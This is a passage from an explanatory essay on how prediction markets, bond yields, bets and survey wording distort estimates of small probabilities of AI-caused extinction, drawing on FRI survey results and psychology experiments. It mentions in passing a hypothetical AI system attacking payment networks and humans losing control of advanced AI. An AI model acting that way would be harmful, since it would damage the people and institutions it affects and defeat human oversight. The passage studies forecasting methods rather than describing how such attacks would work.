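In a disaster that people survive, *m* can be well above one, because an extra dollar matters more to someone who has become poor. Economists often assume that a dollar's value to a person is inversely proportional to the square of that person's consumption. A disaster that cuts a trader's consumption by 42% then makes a dollar about three times as valuable. If *p* is 2%, *s* is 0.5, *m* is 3 and *D* is 0.9, the buyer should pay up to 2.7 cents, which is more than the 2% probability even though half the payouts would fail.

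The cases below are invented. They all use a 2% probability and a discount of 0.9.

| Event | *s* | *m* | Most a buyer should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant disaster that hardly affects traders | 1 | 1 | 1.8 cents |
| Severe disaster, exchange probably survives | 0.9 | 3 | 4.9 cents |
| Severe disaster, exchange may fail | 0.5 | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| Severe disaster, most banks and networks fail | 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 cents |
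| AI disaster that leaves the survivors very rich | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 cents |
| Extinction | 0 | any | 0 |

A maximum price of 2.7 cents from a buyer would imply a probability of 1.1% if the exchange would probably survive, and 10% if most banks and payment networks would fail. Nobody knows *s* or *m* for an AI catastrophe. The exchange might survive a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, or the AI system might have attacked the payment networks first.

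The formula also gives only the most a buyer would pay for YES. In the 2.7-cent example, NO is worth 0.98 × 0.9, or 88.2 cents, to someone who agrees about the probability, so that person won't bet against the disaster unless YES costs more than 11.8 cents. The price could therefore settle anywhere between 2.7 and 11.8 cents without anyone changing their mind about the risk.

### What investors charge for hurricane risk

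Catastrophe bonds are the nearest thing to a large real-money market in disasters. An insurer that fears a bad hurricane season sells a bond, and the investors' money is held in a safe account as collateral. Investors earn the interest on it plus a risk spread, which the insurer pays. If a hurricane meets the bond's terms, the insurer takes some or all of the money. Because the cash is set aside from the start and a hurricane doesn't bring down the financial system, *s* is close to one.

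Risk modellers estimate each bond's expected loss, the share of their money that investors would lose in an average year. If investors wanted only to break even on the disaster risk, the spread would equal the expected loss. In practice it is about twice as large. Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market coupon falls 4.5% in August* (2026) reports market-wide figures from the investment firm Plenum. At the end of August 2026, the spread was 5.05% and the expected loss 2.50%, a ratio of 2.0. A year earlier they were 6.07% and 2.24%, a ratio of 2.7. Investors' total yield in August 2026 exceeded the expected loss by 6.37 percentage points, but 3.81 of those points were interest on the collateral, which investors earn for tying up their money.

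The ratio can change considerably within a few years. According to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026), newly issued bonds paid an average of 4.82 times the expected loss in the second quarter of 2023, 3.14 times in the second quarter of 2025 and 2.29 times in the second quarter of 2026. *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017* (Evans, 2026) reports another decline in October.

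The ratio stays above one for several reasons. The insurer needs cash most just after a hurricane, so a dollar then is worth more to it than a dollar now. Investors want a reward for the chance of losing a lot at once, and US hurricanes account for around 75% of the market's exposure. They also can't be sure the models are right. According to Artemis, actual losses have averaged 0.84% a year, well below today's expected loss, but a few decades of records could easily miss the worst hurricane. These reasons don't explain why the ratio halved in three years, which Artemis attributes to a softer reinsurance market, in which a lot of money competed for the same bonds.

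The ratio is also much larger for the rarest disasters. Some bonds issued in the second quarter of 2026 with expected losses below 1% paid more than ten times the expected loss. The safest bond had an expected loss of 0.13%, and the lowest spread Artemis found on any bond that quarter was 1.95%, so the safest bond would have paid at least 15 times its expected loss.

At the market's average ratio, a price of 3 cents would correspond to a probability of 1.5%, and at a ratio of ten, to 0.3%. These ratios are poor corrections for AI, though. Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because a hurricane in Florida has little effect on the rest of their savings. An AI catastrophe would probably damage everything they own, so they would want a larger reward for insuring against it, if they believed anyone could collect the payout.

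### Paying the pessimist first

A bet can avoid the problem of the missing payout if the person who expects the end of the world receives the money in advance. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Caplan gives the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start of 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before January 1, 2030. Under the terms, the world hasn't ended if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth.

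It is tempting to read a probability from these terms. Suppose a pessimist discounts later money at a yearly rate *r*, for reasons other than extinction. They receive $100 now and expect to repay $200 with probability 1 − *p*, thirteen years later. They break even when

*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^13 / 2.

| Yearly discount rate, after inflation | Chance of doom at which the pessimist breaks even |
|---|---|
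| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | About zero |

The same bet can therefore imply almost any probability from zero to a half. Caplan calls it primarily a bet that real (after-inflation) interest rates stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could double his money without betting. He also says he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any of those cases.

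However likely doom is, a pessimist who can borrow at 4% after inflation would do better with a bank loan than with the bet. On a thirteen-year loan of $100, they would repay about $167 if the world survives and nothing if it doesn't, whereas under the bet they would owe Caplan $200 if the world survives. A pessimist who takes the bet anyway may be unable to borrow at that rate, or may want the publicity. Yudkowsky gave another motive in his terms: using Caplan's record of winning bets to help keep the world intact.

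The risk of default would also lower Caplan's expected return. It would fall from 5.5% a year to 3.7% if he thought he had only an 80% chance of being repaid in a world that survived.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second such bet, with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and owes $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here at the start of 2030. Doubling the money in less than four years amounts to over 18% interest a year. With a 4% discount rate, Colbourn breaks even if the chance of doom is a little over 40%, and a 10% rate lowers that only to about 27%. This shorter bet is therefore better evidence of a strong belief than the first, but it reflects only one person's belief, and the publicity could still be worth a lot to him.

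### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

Millions of people make a similar trade whenever they choose between saving and spending. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates should rise if people expect AI to transform the world soon. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them rich or to kill them, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

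The standard textbook version of the relationship is

real interest rate = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*,

where *ρ* measures impatience, *g* is the expected yearly growth of consumption, *γ* is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. One percentage point of extinction risk a year adds about one point to the interest rate.

Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI is probably decades away or markets are badly wrong. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He thinks this rate rules out strong market confidence in growth of around 30% a year within the next few decades,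 but he doesn't think it is much evidence about milder changes, such as growth of 5% instead of 2% or 3%.

Interest rates are too imprecise to measure small probabilities of extinction. The XPT superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is equivalent to about 0.005% a year, and the AI experts' 3% to about 0.04%. An effect of either size would be too small to detect among the bond market's daily movements. Even a 10% chance of extinction over 30 years would raise rates by only about 0.35 percentage points. Low interest rates are some evidence against a large risk in the near future, but they can't show whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate.

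Traders may also fail to correct the rate. Someone who expects extinction in 20 years and thinks interest rates are too low can bet that they will rise, but the bet pays only if other people become worried while there is still time to spend the winnings. Halperin also assumes that people don't care about leaving money to others and that they respond to fear by saving less. Minneapolis Fed (2026) finds no sign that American households are preparing for either a richer or a poorer future with AI. The saving rate is near historic lows, as we would expect if people feared extinction, but soaring stock prices are a simpler explanation.

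Fear of a disaster that people would survive can lower interest rates, whereas fear of extinction can raise them. Safe bonds still pay when everyone is poorer, so investors who fear such a disaster buy more of them, which lowers their yield. If investors worry about both extinction and a lesser catastrophe, rates might not change.

Models also give conflicting predictions about interest rates if AI goes well. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brought treatments that added decades to people's lives, for example, they might save more now to afford them, which would push rates down. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models households competing for a share of the future AI economy, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16% before the AI arrives.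 But Blockworks reports that in a later model of Maresca's, workers who depend on wages and can't invest in AI save desperately, and the safe interest rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%.

Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields should have risen if faster progress made investors expect either a boom or extinction.

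In the simplest version of Andrews and Farboodi's model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or a world of such plenty that money stops mattering. The 0.098-point drop is about 20 times the total yearly extinction risk implied by the superforecasters' estimates, so it is hard to believe that each release removed that much extinction risk. Andrews and Farboodi list other possible reasons for the fall, including a shift of wealth toward people who save more, and healthier government finances that make US debt safer. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

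*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that bond yields fell after companies released models that they keep on their own servers, and rose after releases of open models that anyone can download. Averaging across all releases would hide part of both reactions. Bond investors seem to respond to AI news, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to turn that response into a probability of catastrophe.

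### Forecasting without money

Platforms that use play money or reputation avoid some of these problems, since forecasters don't need the payout to be worth anything. But people who forecast "no" on extinction can never see themselves lose. Suppose one forecaster gives a 3% chance of extinction by 2030 and another gives zero. If humanity survives, the first gets a Brier score (the squared error, where lower is better) of 0.0009 and the second gets zero. If humanity goes extinct, the 3% forecast would have scored better, but nobody is left to calculate the scores. Similarly, buying NO at 97 cents on a play-money site makes a profit in every outcome where people survive to resolve the market.

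This gives ambitious forecasters a reason to answer zero whatever they believe. The incentive is weak on any one question because a penalty of 0.0009 is tiny, and many people would rather be honest. It could matter more on a site where users compete over small differences in rank. A catastrophe that leaves the platform running doesn't create the same incentive, since someone can still grade the forecasts.

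For a question about 2100, even the reward for saying "no" is too distant to matter much. Forecasters may care more about how their answer looks today, which could lead them to raise their estimate to draw attention to a danger or lower it to avoid seeming foolish. The XPT's organisers avoided the wait by using reciprocal scoring.

### Disaster contracts that exchanges can't or won't offer

US rules keep some disaster contracts off regulated exchanges. A 2010 law gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission the power to bar contracts on terrorism, assassination, war and illegal acts if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Cohen (2026) reports in *Polymarket removes contract allowing wagers on fate of Cornell students* (Associated Press) that the commission bans trading related to activity that is unlawful under federal or state law. The 2010 list doesn't mention AI, but a contract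 on an AI catastrophe that began with a war or a terrorist attack could fall under it.

Polymarket's international platform has offered contracts that might be hard to list in the United States, and has withdrawn some after public anger. In March 2026, it removed a market on whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon by March 31, by June 30 or before 2027. Trading had reached $650,000 or more according to The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026), and close to a million dollars according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*. Polymarket had advertised a 22% chance of a detonation by the end of the year, according to Daily Dot (2026). Most traders could have expected to survive a single detonation and collect. At 4% annual interest, the ten-month wait would account for only about 3 cents of the 22-cent price.

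A month later, Fortune (2026) reported that Polymarket had taken down a market on the rescue of an American airman missing in Iran, after a congressman called such betting a "dystopian death market." There are decent reasons not to run these markets, including the risk that people with secret information will profit from a military attack. But withdrawing them removes some of the few contracts researchers could use to study how traders price disasters. When Polymarket archived the nuclear market, 404 Media found no record of it on the site, although many older bets were still there.

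## How question format and anchors move small probabilities in surveys

Surveys avoid the problems of tied-up money and lost payouts, but respondents have to turn a vague belief into a number. Their answer can depend heavily on the wording of the question and on any other numbers they see. The clearest evidence comes from a survey of the public that FRI ran alongside the XPT.

### One group, two very different answers

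FRI asked 912 college graduates about the same risks it had asked the XPT's participants about. Their median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, and both fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, FRI's research director, says this result made him wonder what FRI had learned by asking superforecasters and experts.

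FRI then surveyed the same group again with a different kind of question. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction.

| Median answer for 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Shown examples and asked for odds | Drop |
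|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| AI extinction | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss from AI extinction drops from 160 million lives to about 270.

The lower answers also have problems, so they aren't necessarily more accurate. The public's 1 in 15 million for all causes is about 650 times lower than the XPT superforecasters' 0.0043% for natural causes alone. The superforecasters could be wrong about asteroids and volcanoes, but a list of examples doesn't give the public a good enough reason to be so much more confident than the superforecasters were.

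The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes hardly changed. It was 40% when people gave percentages and 50% when they gave odds. A ratio of two medians doesn't have to match the ratio in any one person's answers, so this may be partly luck, but it suggests that people had a steadier idea of how AI compares with other dangers than of how large any of the dangers are.

### Examples, odds or a second chance to answer

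The follow-up introduced examples, replaced percentages with odds, and repeated a question that people had already answered. Any of these could have lowered the estimates, and the medians alone can't show how much each contributed.

Readers argued about this in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results. One critic thought the odds format would have a large effect even with very few examples, because people mostly see odds used for lotteries and other remote chances, and percentages used for elections and other uncertain events. Each format would therefore suggest a different range of answers. The critic also felt that a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low but a 1-in-1,000 chance sounds high. Another reader expected the examples to matter more because so many were very unlikely.

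The two of them discussed an experiment that could show whether the rare examples or the odds format leads people to give tiny answers. Researchers would show one group the same rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and show another group odds for fairly common events, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. Tiny answers from the first group would suggest that the examples were responsible, while tiny answers from the second would suggest that the odds format was.

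FRI's later work with the public shows that the examples were at least partly responsible for the low answers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI tried a list without the lowest probabilities and found that several people chose the lowest number on whatever list they saw. He isn't sure how to interpret these answers. These people may be very poor judges of small probabilities, or they may only want to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, "1 in 30 million" is a figure of speech, and multiplying it by the world's population would be a mistake.

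People can also use percentages as figures of speech. Karger recalls a *New York Times* podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. In his paraphrase, she called herself an optimist who leaned toward a low risk, then said about 15%.

Asking the question twice could itself have changed the answers. Someone who has answered "5%" and is then shown the odds of dying from lightning may reasonably suspect that the researchers thought 5% was too high. Very small probabilities are also easier to write as odds, since entering 1 in 30 million as a percentage means typing 0.0000033% and counting the zeros correctly.

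Still, the percentage format didn't stop people from giving low answers. The public's median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.001%, so half of the respondents answered 0.001% or less. Their median for 2050 was 1%, a thousand times higher. The format may therefore have less effect on people who are confident that an event won't happen soon than on people who have only a vague sense that it could happen one day.

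### How far an irrelevant number can pull an answer

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10, and 45 among people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

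In that experiment, anchors 55 points apart produced answers 20 points apart, or 36% of the distance. If anchors had the same proportional effect on orders of magnitude, the 1-in-10-million example would sharply lower the answer of a person who would otherwise say 2%, which is 200,000 times higher. Moving 36% of the way toward the example, measured in powers of ten, would lower their answer to about 1 in 4,200.

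That is an 85-fold drop, far smaller than the 600,000-fold drop in FRI's survey. The comparison is rough, since nobody has shown that anchors near zero work this way. But it suggests that many people in the survey may have started with no numerical belief and taken one from the list, rather than adjusting one they already held.

### Answer scales as hints

The answer options can have a similar effect. In 2000, Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor published experiments in which clinicians read summaries of real psychiatric cases and judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. When the answer scale offered finer distinctions among small probabilities, the clinicians gave lower probabilities. Teaching them how to make such judgments didn't remove the effect.

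A likely reason is that people take the scale as a hint about which answers are normal. An answer of 10% looks cautious on a scale that goes from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, but alarmist on one with several options below 1%.

The same researchers found that people's reactions to a risk depend on how it is described. When they told clinicians that 20 out of every 100 patients like "Mr. Jones" would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him. When they described the risk as a 20% chance, 21% refused. A count of patients seems to make people picture violent individuals, while a percentage is more abstract. This supports the critic's intuition that odds sound worse than percentages. If so, two people who are equally worried about AI could give very different probabilities because one is thinking in odds.

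Answer scales that use words instead of numbers hide most of the information about small risks. In a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 66% of Americans said that AI was "not at all likely" to cause extinction within ten years. This was the lowest option, so it could include people who would have said 0.0001% and people who would have said 3%. In a YouGov poll from the same year, 44% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause the end of the human race. The YouGov question had no time limit, which must explain part of the difference, but neither result can be confidently converted into a probability.

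### Rounding to 1% and saying "fifty-fifty"

Rounding to a whole percentage hardly matters for a probability of about 40%, but rounding 0.2% up to 1% makes it five times larger. In a 2010 paper, Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari studied answers to percent-chance questions in the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans. People mostly answered in multiples of five, except near 0 and 100, where they also used single percentage points. Someone who thinks the chance of AI extinction is 0.2% and answers in whole percentages has to choose between 0% and 1%.

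Manski and Molinari used each person's answers to other questions to judge how coarsely that person was rounding. If someone gives only multiples of ten, an answer of 10% might mean anything from 5% to 15%. By the same reasoning, if someone gives only whole percentages, 1% might mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, and 0% might mean anything up to 0.5%. That last range includes both the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction and a probability of one in a million.

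The direction of the error depends on the person. Someone who wants to make clear that extinction is possible will avoid zero and round 0.2% up to 1%, whereas someone who thinks the idea is silly will round it down to zero. If a survey's median is exactly 1%, it therefore helps to check whether respondents could enter decimals and whether many did.

Some people also say 50% when they mean that they don't know. In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin linked this habit to the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use when they have no idea what will happen. These answers do little harm when an event really is about as likely as not, but they raise the mean when the event is rare. If 96 people say 1% and four say 50%, the mean is nearly 3%, although the median is still 1%.

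### Longer lists make disasters look likelier

People also give different probabilities depending on how the question divides the possibilities. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. With the full diagram, people assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram without several major causes. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that category's share should have risen to about 47%, but people gave it only 14%.

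Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued in 2005 that people start by dividing the probability equally among the listed outcomes and then don't adjust far enough toward what they believe. The effect is called partition dependence because people's answers depend on how the researcher has divided the possibilities.

Suppose a person believes the chance of extinction is 1%, but starts from an equal split across the survey's options and moves 95% of the way to that belief. If the options are "extinction" and "no extinction", the person starts at 50% for extinction and answers 3.45%. If the survey instead divides extinction into four options (AI, nuclear war, a pathogen and a natural disaster) and keeps "no extinction" as the fifth, the person starts at 80% for extinction, and the four answers add up to 4.95%.

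The longer list has the opposite effect on the figure for AI alone. That figure starts at 20% and ends at 1.38% in a list of five outcomes, but starts at 50% and ends at 2.88% when the question is only whether AI will cause extinction. All of these answers are several times the person's actual belief, even though they adjusted nearly all the way to it.

A related effect appeared in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The 5% median came from a question about AI advances in general. A separate group gave a median of 10% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment resulting from human inability to control advanced AI systems. Losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Since the groups were separate, no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves, but the more specific wording seems to have made the danger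 easier to imagine.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that forecasters in tournaments can make this mistake, for example by giving a war in the next three years a lower probability than the total they give to wars starting in each of those years. The XPT superforecasters' median probabilities for separate causes of extinction add up to less than their median for all causes combined, which is the reverse of what partition dependence would produce.

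### Would experts and superforecasters give different answers?

The most quoted estimates come from experts and superforecasters, so it matters whether they would react to odds and examples as the public did. One researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), speaking personally in the discussion under its announcement, expected a weaker effect because the experts mostly had considered views before the tournament and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The researcher also said that FRI had thought a lot about framing when designing the tournament but hadn't spent much time on this issue, and that the size of the effect had surprised them.

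The critic agreed that skilled people would be less affected but replied that an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be large. The critic suggested that asking for odds might lower the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction would then become about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000. This would make the experts slightly less worried than the superforecasters, eliminating the best-known disagreement in the XPT.

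The critic made up those reductions to illustrate the point. In September 2024, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI hadn't yet tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts, though it might later.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the effect would be weaker, because neither superforecasters nor AI experts kept to the range from 1% to 99%. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, and their highest answer for 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero answer. Most AI experts gave answers between 0.1% and near certainty for 2100, but their answers for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

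Changes in forecasts during the tournament also suggest some resistance to anchors. Both groups saw many numbers, including earlier expert estimates in the background material and, later, each other's forecasts. Karger says that the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. If the experts' higher figures had strongly anchored the superforecasters, the superforecasters' median should have risen. But people can resist a number when they know who gave it and disagree with that person's reasons. They have no such reasons to reject when the anchor is a list of accidents with known probabilities.

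Other evidence suggests that skill and knowledge won't remove the effect completely. The answer scale affected the clinicians in the violence experiments even though they were judging the kind of patient they knew from their work. Fox and Clemen found that partition dependence was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. The AI researchers' answers doubled when the wording changed. None of these effects is close to a thousandfold, but the evidence doesn't rule out a tenfold effect, which would be enough to turn the superforecasters' 0.38% into 0.038%.

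### When asking raises the estimate

Asking people about an unlikely event may make it seem more likely to them. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with FRI, describes a long-known pattern in which people treat very unlikely events as impossible until someone asks about them, and then give them too much weight. Researchers see similar overweighting among racetrack bettors, but in a survey the question itself can cause it. Karger and colleagues compare this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, since measuring a belief seems to disturb it.

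If the pattern holds for AI, surveys would tend to report higher probabilities of catastrophe than people assume in everyday life. The survey answers could still be more accurate. Someone who has never thought about AI catastrophe acts as if the probability were zero, which could be a worse estimate than a hurried answer of 2%.

The instability also matters for policy. Morris reports an argument that if forecasters can't reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat a forecast of 0.000001% as 0.001%, to be safe. A reader of the article objected that people rarely think about chances of one in 100 million, so they are more likely to write 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the other way around. That seems plausible when people type percentages, but FRI's odds question suggests that another format could produce the opposite error.

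### Questions that might work better

The simplest remedy is to compare the unknown risk with known ones. Morris suggests naming a risk such as death by lightning and asking whether the forecaster's estimate is higher or lower. Karger tried this on Luisa Rodriguez during their interview. He asked her the odds of a person in the United States dying from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the odds of dying from lightning were about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings were probably more dangerous and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the right answer was about 1 in 50,000.

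In this case the comparison raised the estimate at least fourteenfold and brought it close to the true value. It worked because Rodriguez could reason about lightning and allergies. Few people have a similar basis for judging whether an AI takeover is more likely than a death by lightning, so they may simply copy the number. Karger points out that one success doesn't show that comparisons help on average.

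A researcher can reduce the influence of any one list of example probabilities by randomly giving people different lists. Suppose half the forecasters see examples between 1 in 2 and 1 in 1,000, and the other half see examples between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million. If the two medians for AI extinction are 0.5% and 0.3%, the examples hardly matter, but if they are 0.5% and 0.0005%, we can learn little from either number about what the forecasters believe.

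Another suggestion, from a reader of Morris's article, is to ask forecasters for the order of magnitude first. They would choose a range, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then a figure within it. This should prevent people from rounding 0.2% up to 1% without thinking. But the ranges are also an answer scale, and if they continue down to 1 in a billion, people may infer that low answers are expected.

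The same reader proposed showing people what their answers imply. If someone puts extinction from all biological causes at 1% and extinction from natural pandemics at 0.8%, the survey could show them that they are attributing 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and let them revise. This can reveal contradictions without suggesting a particular number, but it can't detect estimates that are all a thousand times too high if they are consistent with each other.

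Defining the outcome more precisely might also help. The XPT's limit of 5,000 survivors is about one person in 1.6 million. Another commenter on Morris's article suspected that many forecasters were thinking of disasters that kill between 99% and 99.99% of people. Even the worst of these would leave 800,000 survivors, 160 times the limit. Asking separately about several levels of loss would show whether forecasters distinguish between them, but adding outcomes could raise the total through partition dependence.

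Karger and colleagues propose breaking a complicated event into steps and asking about each one, given that the earlier steps have happened. If a catastrophe requires three steps and each has a 10% chance, the catastrophe's probability is 0.1%. This helps because people are more used to thinking about chances of 10% than of 0.1%, but small errors multiply. If respondents put each step at 15%, the answer becomes 0.34%. People can also make the total as low as they like by adding steps and never giving any of them a probability close to 100%.

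Karger and colleagues also suggest reversing some questions. A researcher could ask what number of deaths has only a 1% or 0.1% chance of being exceeded, instead of asking how likely a disaster is to kill more than a certain number of people. Forecasters would then not have to produce a small probability themselves or choose one from a fixed set of answers, though the probabilities in the question could still act as anchors.

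These remedies remain mostly proposals, but researchers can test them on events with known frequencies. They can ask one group for the chance of dying from lightning or a falling fridge as a percentage, ask another group for the odds, and compare both with the records. Pavel Atanasov, who works with FRI, led an experiment like this that had forecasts from a few hundred people by September 2024. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some formats were producing more accurate answers for low probabilities than others, but he wasn't sure the result would hold with more people.

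FRI also planned to test whether top forecasters could judge very small probabilities consistently, and whether they could do so accurately in simulated worlds where the researchers know the answer. A question format that does well in such tests would deserve more trust on AI questions, though it is a large step from these tests to AI questions. People can estimate how often lightning kills from news reports, personal experience and a rough idea of how many people die each year, but they have no similar experience of extinction. The two questions can still feel equally hard, because most people don't know how often lightning kills or how likely AI is to cause extinction.

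## How careless answers, averaging and recruitment change the headline number

Some people answer even well-worded questions carelessly, and their errors don't cancel out when the probability they believe is near zero. Someone who believes the chance is 0.1% but types a number at random can easily be 50 percentage points too high, and can be at most 0.1 points too low.

Suppose 95% of respondents answer 0.1% and the other 5% pick numbers at random between 0 and 100. The random answers average 50%, so the mean is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 50, or 2.6%. That is 26 times the answer most respondents gave, while the median is still 0.1%. Even if only 1% of respondents answered at random, the mean would be 0.6%. If the careful respondents had all said 50%, the random answers would not have changed the mean.

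### How many people answer carelessly

Yes-or-no surveys about rare things have the same problem. StatsChat's *Measurement error and rare events* (2012), a post on a New Zealand statistics blog, uses the example of a survey asking people whether aliens have ever abducted them. Nearly all the errors will be false "yes" answers, because almost nobody can give a false "no". StatsChat's *Difficulties in interpreting rare responses in surveys* (2013) gives a real example from a US health survey. Of the 5,340 women who reported a pregnancy, 45 (0.8%) reported a virgin pregnancy, though the true rate must be close to zero.

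Even very low error rates can mislead. In *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner consider a survey of 19,500 US citizens and 500 non-citizens in which one citizen in a thousand ticks the wrong citizenship box. About 19 citizens then appear as non-citizens. If 70% of citizens vote, about 13 of the 19 will be voters, so 2.5% of apparent non-citizens will seem to vote even if no real non-citizens do. Ansolabehere and his colleagues think errors like this fully explain a 2014 finding that some non-citizens vote. The researchers who made that finding disagree, but their dispute doesn't affect the calculation.

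Bad answers are far more common in opt-in polls, where people sign themselves up, often for a reward. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, compared six online sources for the Pew Research Center, with at least 10,000 interviews from each. They counted a respondent as bogus for taking the survey more than once, claiming to live outside the United States, giving several irrelevant written answers, or approving of everything. Between 4% and 7% of respondents from the four opt-in sources were bogus, compared with 1% in the two panels that recruited from randomly chosen home addresses. Common checks missed most of the bogus respondents. For example, 84% of them passed a question that told them to choose "Silver" if they were paying attention.

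However, these people leaned toward positive answers rather than answering at random, even when Kennedy and colleagues excluded those who approved of everything. It isn't obvious which way they would lean on AI extinction, so the example with 5% random answers has a realistic error rate, but its pattern of errors may be unrealistic.

Young respondents in opt-in polls can be much less reliable. The television station WPXI describes a 2022 Pew experiment in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. In a widely reported poll, one in five young Americans said the Holocaust was a myth, but Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls the poll almost certainly wrong. According to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026), opt-in surveys are also increasingly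 vulnerable to fraud that uses AI.

Fraud is less of a worry when organisers choose whom to invite, but experts make mistakes too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 196 of the 2,778 participants in the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave an event a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one. The organisers deleted these impossible answers. They couldn't check the extinction answers in the same way, because each person gave only one number. One XPT participant recalled similar mistakes in the tournament, as well as a forecaster who expected fewer than 100 people ever to live in the future.

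### Three ways to combine the same answers

Besides the median and the mean, forecasters often use the geometric mean of odds. They convert each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the odds of all *n* people together, and take the *n*th root. They then convert the result, *o*, back into a probability, *o*/(1 + *o*). For probabilities near zero, this amounts to averaging the orders of magnitude, so 0.01% and 1% average to about 0.1%.

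The three rules can disagree enormously about a divided group. Here is an invented one with five members.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three say 0.01%, two say 10% | 0.01% | 4.0% | 0.17% |
| Two say 0.01%, three say 10% | 10% | 6.0% | 0.67% |

When one person moves from the low camp to the high camp, the median rises a thousandfold, the geometric mean fourfold, and the mean by 50%. The median protects well against a few careless answers, which is a strong reason for FRI to report it. But it ignores how far the other answers are from the middle, and in a group with two camps it depends on which camp is larger.

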